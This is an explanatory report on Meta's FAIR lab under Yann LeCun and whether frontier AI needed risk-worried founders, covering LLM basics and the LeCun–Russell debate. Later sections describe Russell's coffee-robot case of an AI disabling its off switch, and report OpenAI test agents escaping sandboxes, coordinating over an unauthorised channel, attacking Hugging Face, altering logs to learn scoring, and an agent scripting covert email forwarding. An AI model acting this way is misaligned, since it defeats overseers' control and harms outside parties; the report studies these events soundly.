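# Facebook AI Research under Yann LeCun, and whether frontier AI needed founders who feared it

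## Facebook AI Research from 2013 to 2026, and the terms used here

Facebook AI Research (FAIR) is the basic research laboratory of the company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Facebook founded it in December 2013 and hired Yann LeCun, a French-American computer scientist at New York University, to run it. When Facebook renamed itself Meta Platforms in 2021, the lab kept its initials and became Fundamental AI Research. Its staff work on computer vision, translation, speech and the general theory of machine learning, and they have published much of what they found. The two products that matter most here are PyTorch, a free software library for building neural networks, and the first Llama, a language model from February 2023.

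FAIR is only one part of Meta's AI work. Since 2023, other teams at the company have built the models most people associate with Meta, so Meta's successes and failures are not necessarily FAIR's.

### Who ran the lab, and where it sat in the company

From 1988, LeCun led the development of convolutional neural networks at Bell Labs. Banks later used this design for recognising images to read cheques. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. According to Fortune (2025), he joined Facebook in December 2013 as the lab's founding director. Digital Watch's *Meta brings back Robert Fergus to lead AI lab* puts the founding in 2014, but Facebook announced LeCun's appointment on 9 December 2013, so 2013 is the better date.

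LeCun directed FAIR until 2018. Jérôme Pesenti, previously chief technology officer of IBM's big data group, then took over managing Facebook's AI research, and LeCun became chief AI scientist, a post he held until late 2025. LeCun was therefore no longer managing FAIR between 2019 and early 2023, when it fell behind in language models. He remained its most famous member and most public voice, and people still tend to speak of it as his lab throughout.

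The next head was Joelle Pineau, a professor at McGill University who had joined in 2017 to lead a new FAIR lab in Montreal. She had run all of FAIR for two years when she announced her departure in April 2025, according to Goldman (2025) in *Meta’s AI research lab is ‘dying a slow death,’ some insiders say*. Rob Fergus replaced her. Fergus had helped LeCun found the lab and, Digital Watch reported, returned after five years as a research director at DeepMind. He was still head of FAIR in June 2026, when Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026) listed a new security researcher among the people reporting to him. By then LeCun had his own company, Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, which began as a project inside FAIR, according to Observer.

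The lab's place in the company changed more often than its leadership. In February 2023, the month it released the first Llama, Meta created GenAI, a product-oriented organisation that took over Llama from FAIR. Meta reorganised the product side again in May 2025. According to Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* (2025), an AI products team took charge of the chatbot and the AI features in Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, a unit named AGI Foundations took charge of Llama, and FAIR stayed outside both.

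That arrangement lasted about five weeks. The following month Meta bought a 49% non-voting stake in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, for $14.3 billion. According to The Next Web (2026), it also brought in Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new division. The division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, absorbed both FAIR and GenAI. Since a further reorganisation in August 2025 it has had four groups. FAIR is one of them, and another, TBD Lab, builds the large language models. The division's name marks a change of aim. In June 2025 Fortune (2025) pointed out that FAIR had never claimed to be pursuing superintelligence, AI that exceeds human ability, and that LeCun avoided even the more modest term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which usually means a system about as intelligent as a person.

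FAIR has shrunk since. In October 2025 Meta cut roughly 600 of the division's several thousand jobs, including some at FAIR, while still hiring for TBD Lab, according to Axios' *Meta slashes jobs in its AI operations* (2025). FAIR still exists under its own name. Its researchers presented work on brain recordings, simulated molecules and computer-checked mathematics at an October 2026 summit described in Meta's *Advancing Science Together* (2026).

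The newer teams do the chatbot work, which has moved quickly. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (8 April 2026) announced the first of the Muse models, which succeeded Llama. Meta released another set, Muse Wonder, on 12 October (Riley, *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models*, 2026). On 22 November, Wang posted a warning that humanity might lose control of superintelligent systems, which he described as "arriving". TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes it at length. He was responding to a claim, which nobody had yet checked, that a mathematician at Anthropic had used the company's AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis (Giella, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, 2026). LeCun had spent years publicly dismissing fears of that kind. Wang joined Meta more than eleven years after the lab began, so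 his alarm can't have been a motive for founding it.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 December 2013 | Facebook announces its AI lab, with Yann LeCun as director |
| 2017 | FAIR releases PyTorch |
| 2018 | Jérôme Pesenti takes over as manager; LeCun becomes chief AI scientist |
| 2021 | Facebook becomes Meta; FAIR becomes Fundamental AI Research |
| 15 November 2022 | Meta puts Galactica, a language model for science, online and withdraws it after three days |
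| February 2023 | FAIR releases the first Llama; Meta sets up GenAI |
| April 2025 | Meta releases Llama 4; Joelle Pineau announces that she will leave FAIR |
| May 2025 | Rob Fergus returns to lead FAIR |
| June 2025 | Meta buys 49% of Scale AI and forms Meta Superintelligence Labs under Alexandr Wang |
| October 2025 | Meta cuts about 600 AI jobs, some of them at FAIR |
| November 2025 | LeCun confirms that he is leaving Meta |
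| 8 April 2026 | Meta releases Muse Spark |
| October 2026 | Meta releases Muse Wonder and an open-weight version of Muse Spark |
| 22 November 2026 | Wang warns that humanity could lose control of superintelligence |

### How a large language model works

A large language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes the probability of each possible next piece. To write a paragraph, it picks a likely piece, adds it to the end and repeats the calculation. The best-known early example is GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020. ChatGPT, Claude and Meta's Llama and Muse Spark all use models of this kind.

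The pieces are called tokens. A short common word is usually one token, and a long or rare word splits into several, so an English token averages about three quarters of a word. Researchers measure training text in tokens. GPT-3 was trained on roughly 300 billion, or about 225 billion words.

How the program processes its input depends on its parameters, also called weights. These are numbers, at first random, by which the program multiplies its input at each step of the calculation. GPT-3 has 175 billion of them, which would fill a 350-gigabyte file at two bytes each. The model consists of that file and a fairly short piece of code that sets the order of the multiplications.

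Pretraining is the process that turns random parameters into useful ones. The training software feeds the model a passage, has it predict each next token, and compares each prediction with the actual token. If the model gave the correct token a probability p, its error on that token is −ln p, which is about 0.7 when p is one half and about 4.6 when p is one in a hundred. The software then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this over the whole collection of text. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct answer is always the next token. Pretraining can therefore use most of the public internet, which also makes it very expensive.

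After pretraining, a model continues text but doesn't reliably answer questions, since a list of questions on the internet often continues with more questions. Developers therefore fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples. In the version that made ChatGPT possible, people write good answers to sample requests and the model trains on those. The model then produces several answers to the same request, and people rank them. Developers use the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a person would prefer. They then adjust the language model so that the reward model scores its answers higher. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback. It needs far less computation than pretraining but a lot of human labour, and it changes a model's behaviour much more than its knowledge.

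All this multiplication runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips originally designed for video games. They suit the task because they do thousands of simple calculations at once. Most AI labs buy theirs from Nvidia.

After training a model, a developer can keep the file of parameters on its own servers and let customers send requests to the model, as OpenAI does with its leading models, or it can publish the file for anyone to download. A model whose parameters are published has open weights, though the developer may still withhold the training data and code and attach conditions to the licence. Anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model privately, fine-tune it for a new purpose or train away its refusals, and the developer has no practical way to recall it. Meta released Llama 2 in 2023 with open weights and free commercial use. Observer credits the release with making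 Meta a rare counterweight, among the largest technology firms, to more closed rivals.

### Counting the computation

The amount of arithmetic that goes into pretraining is the most useful single measure of how ambitious a model was. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A good approximation for the total is

C = 6ND

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from two stages. Running a token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards from the error, to find out how each parameter should change, costs about twice as much again, or four operations. Two and four make six.

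For GPT-3, N is 175 billion and D about 300 billion:

C ≈ 6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP

One GPU sustaining 10¹⁴ operations a second, a plausible rate for a good chip of that period, would need about a hundred years to do that many operations. A thousand such GPUs would finish in a little over five weeks, if nothing broke. Facebook could easily afford a run of this size, so the price of the hardware alone doesn't explain why it lacked such a model.

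People in the field use "scaling" to mean raising a model's ability by increasing its size, its training data and the computation together. Under the formula, doubling both N and D multiplies the compute by four.

The formula counts only one training run. It leaves out failed runs, the small experiments that precede a large run, fine-tuning, and the compute used to serve users afterwards. In a mixture-of-experts model, only some of the parameters work on any given token, so N is the number of parameters used per token. The open-weight version of Muse Spark, for instance, has 816 billion parameters but uses 42 billion at a time, and putting in the larger figure would overstate the compute by a factor of about nineteen.

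### The other labs, and the question

A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or very near the best measured capability at the time of its release. People use "frontier-capable" more loosely, for a lab that has the money, staff and chips to build a frontier model, a lab whose results are used in other labs' frontier models, or a lab that trains a near-frontier model itself. FAIR's record looks quite different depending on the meaning, and switching between meanings in an argument leads to conclusions that the evidence doesn't support. Meta's lag behind a rival is the time between the rival first reaching a level of capability and Meta first matching it.

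This report compares Facebook AI Research with three rivals. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind, a London laboratory, in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others started OpenAI, which makes the GPT models and ChatGPT, as a non-profit in San Francisco in 2015. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which develops Claude, in 2021.

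Each of the three had at least one founder who thought AGI could be catastrophic if built badly. This concern extended to existential risk, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. FAIR had LeCun, who thought this fear was misplaced, and the backing of one of the richest companies in the world. Did frontier AI need founders who feared it, or would money, talent and compute have been enough?

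## The argument that frontier AI did not need founders worried about risk

The idea that fear of AGI helped create frontier AI comes largely from people who share the fear. Oliver Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, which maintains LessWrong, an online forum that has hosted discussion of AGI risk since 2009. In January 2023 his team decided to close a Berkeley office it provided for people working on such risks, and Habryka told its users why he had come to doubt the whole enterprise. He and his colleague Ben Pace published the messages as *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (2023). Habryka wrote that ideas about AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), the effective altruism movement and the rationality community around LessWrong "played a pretty substantial role in the founding of the three leading AGI labs", by which he meant DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He thought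 they had had "a quite large counterfactual effect on AI timelines", meaning that AGI would be further off if these people had done something else.

He was more careful in an earlier message, from October 2022. He observed that people worried about AGI had made a very substantial share of the progress towards it, and took this as a sign that thinking about AGI all day makes researchers better at building it. Another possible explanation he gave was that these communities attract clever people who are open to strange ideas, and who might have done well in AI whatever they feared. He thought this less likely, but offered no way to distinguish between the two explanations.

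The economist Tyler Cowen replied to Habryka in April 2023 in *EA, AI, and the rationality community*, a post on his blog Marginal Revolution. He accepted the history, congratulated the movements on their influence, and argued that nobody can separate funding AI safety from AI progress. He called the "Doomsters" "de facto the greatest accelerationists", but for a different reason from Habryka's. He thought talk of extinction hands AI to the national security establishment, which he evidently did not expect to regulate it cautiously. Although Habryka regrets the influence and Cowen doesn't, their agreement about its size is not independent evidence, because Cowen was commenting on Habryka's paragraph and added no history of his own.

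### Links between risk-worried circles and the three labs

At DeepMind, Shane Legg is the clearest case of a founder worried about risk. His doctoral thesis won a prize from the Singularity Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation for research on AGI and its dangers, and in 2011 he ranked AI as the gravest risk of the century. DeepMind's first money came through similar circles. Demis Hassabis met the investor Peter Thiel at a Singularity conference in 2010 and got $2 million from him when nobody else would invest, Hassabis's biographer Sebastian Mallaby said at an event in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series*. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* credits Yudkowsky with a part in the introduction. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has paid for much research on AI risk, invested later, though popular accounts often call him an original backer. In a comment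 on *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, he wrote that he joined the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1%.

OpenAI's founders were reacting to DeepMind. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if so, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first (*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*). Musk worried that DeepMind's Demis Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship", according to messages quoted in Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*. Fearing AGI in the wrong hands is a little different from fearing AGI that nobody controls. A commenter on *OpenAI Email Archives* adds that Altman and Musk had both read *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on how AI might escape human control, and had met Bostrom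 by the end of 2015.

Two other pieces of evidence about OpenAI are weaker than they look. Altman tweeted in February 2023 that Yudkowsky was "critical in the decision to start openai", and The Spectator repeats this as straightforward credit. In the same tweet, reproduced by Smoking Robot (2023), Altman also said that Yudkowsky had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else. Yudkowsky had spent years warning against that, so Altman was probably needling him, and the private email from 2015 is better evidence of motive. The other piece of evidence is a $30 million grant from Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism, which gave its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, a seat on OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) disclosed that Karnofsky shared a house with Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.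 The grant shows how close the two circles were, but it came more than a year after OpenAI's launch and can't have caused it.

The link is clearest at Anthropic, which the two Amodeis went on to lead. When it raised its first $124 million, Anthropic (2021) described itself as an AI safety and research company. It said its team's earlier work included both GPT-3 and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper on how machine-learning systems cause accidents. Sam Bankman-Fried, then a major donor to effective altruist causes, led the next round, and Anthropic named Tallinn among the other investors.

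The three cases are linked. According to Mallaby, Musk told Hassabis that a colony on Mars would keep humanity safe if anything went wrong on Earth. Hassabis replied that an AI could build its own rocket and follow him. After a long silence, Musk said that he wanted to do AI too. He tried to buy DeepMind, failed, and helped start OpenAI, and Anthropic's founders later came from OpenAI. Thiel's $2 million may therefore have helped bring about all three labs. This strengthens Habryka's claim in one way, since a small push in 2010 could have had large effects, but it also means that the claim rests on fewer separate events than a list of three suggests.

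Mallaby also said that every early AI lab began with people telling each other not to destroy humanity. Facebook's lab, under LeCun, was an exception.

### The argument from FAIR

That exception is the basis of an argument against Habryka, which runs as follows.

1. The people who founded and led FAIR did not act out of fear of AGI.
2. FAIR arose, and did its work, independently of the labs whose founders did.
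3. FAIR became frontier-capable.
4. Money, talent and compute got it there.

Therefore frontier AI did not need founders worried about risk.

The conclusion follows only if all four premises hold. LeCun's record makes it easy to accept that fear didn't drive the lab, but the independence premise is much more doubtful, not least because Mark Zuckerberg had tried to buy DeepMind. Without that premise, the argument shows only that a rich company without worried founders could follow where others had already gone. Few people deny that, and it is compatible with everything Habryka wrote.

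One has to test the claim that FAIR became frontier-capable separately for each meaning of the phrase. Two of Meta's models serve well. FAIR's researchers built OPT-175B to match GPT-3, gave it the same number of parameters, and trained it on 992 Nvidia A100 GPUs. Llama 3.1 405B came out two years later. Meta trained its 405 billion parameters on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the formula C = 6ND gives

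C ≈ 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

or about 120 times the figure for GPT-3.

| Meaning of "frontier-capable" | OPT-175B (May 2022) | Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| The lab has the money, staff and chips for a frontier model | Yes. Meta could have paid for a much larger run | Yes. Meta used up to 16,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs |
| Other labs use its results in their frontier models | Little sign of it | Little sign of it; developers mostly used the model to train smaller ones |
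| The lab trains a near-frontier model itself | No. It roughly matched GPT-3, by then almost two years old, and Google's newer PaLM was stronger | Yes, for Meta, whose own tests put it close to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GenAI built it, not FAIR |

If "frontier-capable" means having money, talent and compute, FAIR qualified long before it had trained any large language model. But under that definition, saying that money, talent and compute made FAIR frontier-capable only repeats that it had them. It doesn't show that anyone would have used them to build a frontier model.

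If the phrase instead covers a lab whose results go into other people's frontier models, FAIR easily qualifies, whatever one thinks of OPT or Llama, because it developed PyTorch. OpenAI adopted PyTorch as its standard tool in 2020. But those frontier models belong to OpenAI and similar labs, whose founders worried about risk, so they can't show that frontier AI could do without such founders.

That leaves training a near-frontier model oneself, the only sense in which FAIR's case could count against Habryka. OPT-175B doesn't meet this standard. Llama 3.1 405B does, but FAIR didn't train it, so the advocate has to replace "FAIR" with "Meta" throughout. This change is reasonable, but it makes independence harder to defend, because Meta in 2024 was working after the whole industry had seen GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4.

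### Three beliefs that people run together

"Worried about AGI" often refers to three separate beliefs: that AGI could be catastrophic, that it is reachable soon, and that scaling is the way to reach it. They seem to belong together partly because Dario Amodei held all three. The blogger henryaj, in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, retells the journalist Karen Hao's account of how Amodei wanted to train one language model on all ten thousand Nvidia GPUs in a supercomputer that Microsoft was about to deliver to OpenAI. Many of his colleagues doubted that it would work, and some preferred to scale up gradually. So belief in scaling was a minority view for a while, even inside a lab that worried founders had started.

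Legg held the first two beliefs without betting on scaled-up language models. TIME reported in 2023 that he led DeepMind's technical work on AGI safety and that, more than two decades earlier, he had put even odds on human-level AI by 2028. In *From academia to industry*, Legg described DeepMind's original plan as a combination of machine learning and systems neuroscience, the study of how brain circuits work together. DeepMind had an early forecast, a founder who feared the outcome and Google's money, but Mallaby says it wasn't really worried about OpenAI until ChatGPT.

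Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, did much of the work that made modern AI possible while thinking Legg's date was absurd. They did not develop neural networks in the 1980s because they believed AGI was near. According to TIME, both abruptly changed their minds in 2023 and began to predict, with great concern, human-level AI within five to twenty years. LeCun disagrees with them about the danger, and he also doubts that scaling language models leads to human-level AI.

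Noam Shazeer is a good example of someone who believed in large language models without fearing them. He was one of the inventors of the transformer, the design behind GPT-3. He pressed Google to release a large chatbot to the public, and left in 2021 to build chatbots at his own company, Character.AI. Fear of AGI played no obvious part in either decision.

Believing that AGI is possible is different from fearing it, so one can ask which belief frontier AI depended on. In the LessWrong discussion *OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic, etc. should shut down*, one participant argued that the rush towards AGI was "mostly spearheaded by believers" and owed less to raw financial incentives. A believer in this sense thinks AGI is possible and has a route to it, but can be cheerful about the result, so remarks like this support Habryka less than people often assume. The same participant was confident that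 no major organisation outside the three labs had a solid plan for AGI, which has proved a poor guide to who could build strong models. If FAIR lacked belief in AGI, then frontier AI needed people with a plan, whether optimists or pessimists, and the fear was incidental.

A good reply is that fear of AI brought clever people to the subject years before there was a product to sell, and some of them then found the methods that worked. Around 2010, few people took near-term AGI seriously, and many of those who did had come to it through writing about its dangers. Legg told TIME that when he raised the subject with job applicants, a lot of people found it "completely bonkers". Mallaby's account of Thiel as the only investor willing to fund DeepMind also suggests how rare such people were. On the technical side, henryaj argues that a small group of effective altruists worked out early how predictably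 language models improve with size, which made it much less risky to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run. He also admits that all of it might have happened anyway.

### What one lab can prove

If one lab reached the frontier without founders worried about risk, and without relying on labs that had them, then frontier AI did not need such founders, however many other labs had them.

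FAIR alone can't establish that money, talent and compute are sufficient to produce frontier AI, because other organisations with enough of all three might still fail. Its record gives some evidence that they are not sufficient. Facebook had all three in 2020 and 2021, but it didn't have a language model to match GPT-3 in either year. A defender can fairly answer that the three are sufficient given a few more years, but this changes the question from whether frontier AI would exist to when it would.

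Whether frontier AI needed risk-motivated founders to exist at all and whether they made it arrive much sooner are separate questions that need different evidence. The stronger claim is that without these founders, AI would never have reached a given level, such as that of GPT-4. Habryka made the milder claim that it would have reached that level much later. Guesses at the delay range from six months to more than a decade.

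If Meta was independent of the worried labs, its history limits the possible answers. It would have built the same model at the same time without them, so T′ can be no later than the date F on which Meta matched the leader. This gives

T′ − T ≤ F − T

and the right-hand side is Meta's lag. GPT-4 appeared in March 2023 and Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, so the speed-up at that level would be sixteen months at most. GPT-3 and OPT-175B give a ceiling of just under two years.

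If Meta learned what to build from OpenAI and DeepMind, the inequality fails, because F is the date Meta arrived with their help, and T′ could be much later. A short lag would then be evidence of how quickly Meta could copy a result, but only weak evidence of how soon Meta would have found it alone.

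## What LeCun and Meta's other leaders believed about AI risk

The argument from FAIR starts with the claim that the lab's founders and leaders did not act out of fear of AGI. This is easy to establish for LeCun. In June 2023, he called talk of an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous" (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). He later told Forlini that he wasn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*).

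His reasons need more sorting out. Over the years he has made five claims:

1. Intelligence does not bring a drive to dominate.
2. Engineers can build objectives and guardrails into a machine that keep it safe.
3. Language models can't plan or understand the physical world, so they won't become the machines people fear.
4. Progress will be gradual, which leaves time to correct mistakes.
5. Regulatory capture, in which large companies shape the rules to shut out rivals, is a bigger danger than extinction.

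LeCun doesn't need all of these claims to be true. If good safeguards are easy to build, it hardly matters how quickly language models improve. If language models are a dead end, today's systems are fairly safe even with poor safeguards.

### Intelligence and the drive to dominate

In September 2019 Scientific American published *Don't Fear the Terminator*, an essay by LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador. They argued that AI never had to evolve, so it has no survival instinct and none of the urge to dominate that comes from one. They compared intelligence to horns, saying that neither makes an animal domineering.

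LeCun posted the essay on Facebook, and several well-known researchers argued about it in the comments. Ben Pace, Habryka's colleague, copied the exchange into *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* (2019). A commenter, Elliot Olds, raised the standard objection that almost any goal gives an agent reason to want the same few means, such as staying switched on and gaining power. AI safety researchers call this instrumental convergence. For example, an AI trying to make as much money as possible on the stock market would resist a shutdown, because a shutdown would stop it making money.

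Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, reduced this to a toy Markov decision process, which lists the possible situations, the actions available in each, the odds of what follows, and the rewards. A robot earns a reward only for fetching coffee. A human might switch it off on the way, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. If the coffee is worth 1 and the chance that the human interferes is ε, the robot's expected reward is 1 − ε if it leaves the button alone and 1 if it presses it. Whenever ε is above zero, the best plan therefore includes pressing the button, even though nobody gave the robot any hatred or fear of death.

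LeCun replied that designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to leave out a safeguard, and compared the omission to building cars without brakes. He is right that the repair is simple in the toy problem. If the robot receives a penalty c for pressing the button, its expected reward for doing so falls to 1 − c, so it leaves the human alone whenever c is larger than ε. But Zador, defending LeCun, had mentioned that a powerful robot could instead put an impenetrable forcefield around its off switch. Russell answered that he wanted to prevent that too. The penalty for pressing the button doesn't apply to the forcefield, so a robot with one expects the full reward of 1 again. Each penalty covers only a specific action, and Richard Mallah, another participant, thought there were too many such caveats for anyone to write them all down.

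LeCun also replied that the robot no longer needs to survive once it has delivered the coffee. That is true of the coffee robot, but the job of Olds's trading system never ends. He added that a very intelligent machine would still be physically vulnerable, as people are to viruses. He also argued that a machine built solely to neutralise a rogue AI would beat it, given similar computing resources, because specialised machines beat general ones. This works only if someone notices the rogue AI in time and has similar computing power available.

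Russell was right on the narrow point that a machine can have reason to protect itself without any instinct to do so. LeCun said he understood this perfectly well, but thought it would matter only in a fantasy world where people clever enough to build superintelligent machines gave them "moronic objectives". Their real disagreement was about whether the engineers would be competent. Yoshua Bengio, who acted as a kind of mediator in 2019, has since become much more worried. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*, reported Bengio's warning that machines with their own "preservation goals" could threaten humanity within ten years.

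### Building the safeguards in

LeCun offered Facebook as an example of a company correcting itself. He said it had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. Russell thought this proved his case, since a capable company had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. LeCun found the story unremarkable. He agreed that nobody can foresee every effect of a fixed set of incentives, and said people must therefore be able to change a machine's objective whenever bad effects appear. He doubted only that anyone would accidentally build a system that had a bad objective nobody could modify and enough power to threaten humanity.

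He gave this idea an engineering form in June 2022, in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. The machine he proposed has a world model, which predicts what would follow from a possible action. Another component proposes sequences of actions, and a cost module scores the situations to which the world model expects them to lead. The machine then carries out the sequence with the lowest total cost. For a predicted situation s, the cost is

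C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

The intrinsic cost (IC) contains basic drives and prohibitions that engineers build in and the machine can't alter. TC comes from a "critic" that learns from experience to predict future intrinsic cost. Guardrails in such a machine would be part of the calculation that produces every action. A chatbot's refusals, by contrast, come from fine-tuning, and more fine-tuning can remove them.

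A machine that searches for the lowest cost will also find the places where the cost function is wrong. Bengio raised a version of this problem in 2019, when he replied to LeCun's suggestion that if AI systems became clever enough to evade the objectives people set, equally powerful systems could set the objectives. LeCun had in mind the discriminator in a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network generates images and another judges them. Bengio said that such judges tend to be biased, and that a generator optimised against a fixed judge ends up producing a single kind of output. He liked Russell's alternative, a machine that is uncertain what people want and keeps to cautious actions until it is confident that it will do no harm.

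LeCun's answer was that machines are easier to correct than people. Societies can shape human behaviour only from outside, through education and law, whereas engineers can rewrite a machine's objective directly. That is a real advantage, but engineers don't always know what a change will do. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, OpenAI disclosed on 18 November 2026 that one of its agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) had written scripts to copy outgoing email secretly to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. OpenAI suspected, but wasn't certain, that the cause was training meant to help models resist prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in text that a model reads. If so, one safeguard led to behaviour that other safeguards exist to stop. OpenAI's agents run on language models, not LeCun's design, so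 this is evidence against safeguards being easy to engineer in general more than against his particular plan.

In 2019, Bengio guessed that LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell wouldn't accept the remaining risk. A 0.1% chance of losing eight billion people is an expected loss of eight million, so Russell didn't have to be very pessimistic to hold his position. For LeCun to be comfortable, the chance would have to be far smaller than 0.1%.

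### The attack on Hugging Face

LeCun also argued in 2019 that the debate was premature. He wrote that essentially no AI system was autonomous, and that until somebody had at least the beginning of a design for one, he and Russell were "arguing about the sex of angels".

By July 2026 OpenAI was testing large numbers of agents on cybersecurity problems. Between 11 and 13 July some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source models and datasets. According to Sky News Arabia's *باحث سابق في غوغل يحذر من خطر جائحة بالذكاء الاصطناعي*, OpenAI had been running the models with relaxed controls. The models got past the barriers between them and the internet, and also reached parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated independently and found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised channel and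 about 700 had joined the attack. The investigators thought the agents' main aim was probably to learn how the test was scored. They also found changes to some of the logs the agents could reach, but no changes to the conversation records they reviewed.

LeCun told Forlini that he had "zero concerns" about such incidents and called them "totally preventable". He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do", and that the sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed".

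LeCun is right about the sandboxes. METR's finding about motive also supports him, since agents trying to find out how a test is marked aren't trying to rule anyone. But OpenAI had asked its agents to solve cybersecurity problems, not to break into another company or organise in private. In its technical report, quoted by Hindustan Times, OpenAI called the models' actions "unintended" and a by-product of their attempts to solve the evaluations. LeCun's description is accurate only if asking for a result includes asking for whatever means the agent finds, which is the problem Russell's coffee robot illustrates.

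LeCun's explanation also fits badly with his position in 2019, when he relied on designers not being stupid enough to leave out safeguards. In 2026 he blames designers who left them out, and says many AI labs lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. He can still say that people learn from accidents, and that this one did limited damage. In November, Russell called it a loss of control and said the agents had taken over a large part of OpenAI's computing infrastructure. OpenAI detected suspicious activity inside its systems only on 19 July, six days after the attack ended. One incident of this size is little evidence about human extinction, but it shows that a leading lab can overlook safeguards.

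### What language models can't do

According to Fortune (2026), LeCun said at Davos in January 2026 that language models would never reach humanlike intelligence. He gives his reasons in LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a long conversation with a Google executive.

A language model can compute a probability for every possible next token because its vocabulary is finite. LeCun says that doing the same for every possible next frame of a video is intractable, and that much of the detail is unpredictable. He therefore argues that a system learning about the world should ignore such detail and predict only a summary, as a physicist predicts the pressure of a gas without following its molecules. His joint-embedding predictive architecture trains one network to produce the summary and another to make predictions in terms of it.

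Planning is a separate problem. A planner imagines several courses of action, predicts the result of each and picks the best, whereas a pure language model produces one token after another. LeCun also thinks that fine-tuning can cover only common questions, and that a model that seemed brilliant will give nonsensical answers to some of the infinitely many others people can ask.

He turned this into a testable prediction on Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022. He described putting an object on a table and pushing the table. Everyone knows that the object moves too, but LeCun believed that no text explained this, and said that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner pointed out that a year after the podcast, GPT-4 reasoned about physical interactions with ease.

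People constantly write about trays, carts and ships that carry things along, so the regularity in LeCun's example was in the text even if nobody had stated it as a rule. That leaves him with two weak defenses. GPT-4 could take images as input, so it may have learned from more than text, and his example had been public for a year before the model's release. A narrower claim still holds, that describing the moving table is much easier than building a robot that can clear it.

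In June 2023 LeCun also predicted that language models would soon be obsolete, according to a commenter on Karl von Wendt's *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023). More than three years later, the leading labs still build on them. LeCun told Manyika, however, that systems which generate many candidate answers and use a second network to choose among them perform a primitive search and are no longer pure language models. This is partly fair, but it makes his forecast hard to test, because he can credit any success to the added parts.

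He has also narrowed the claim. In Seoul on 12 October 2026, he said that current AI merely reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated, except in mathematics and software development (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). Those are large exceptions, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face needed little besides software skills. In mathematics, the Riemann hypothesis proof that Levent Alpoge found with Claude prompted Alexandr Wang's warning in November. The proof has passed several important computer checks, according to Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'*, and Scientific American reported that independent mathematicians consider it almost certainly valid. Wang expects models to automate AI research, which he thinks is far less demanding than that problem. If he is right, a system that doesn't understand tables could still be dangerous.

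### Gradual progress and the Munk Debate

According to 박's report, LeCun also said in Seoul that a superhuman system can't suddenly appear and rule over people, because AI improves bit by bit in many areas. He added that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. He had made a similar comparison in 2019, when he told Russell that early jetliners lost wings and early cars had no seat belts.

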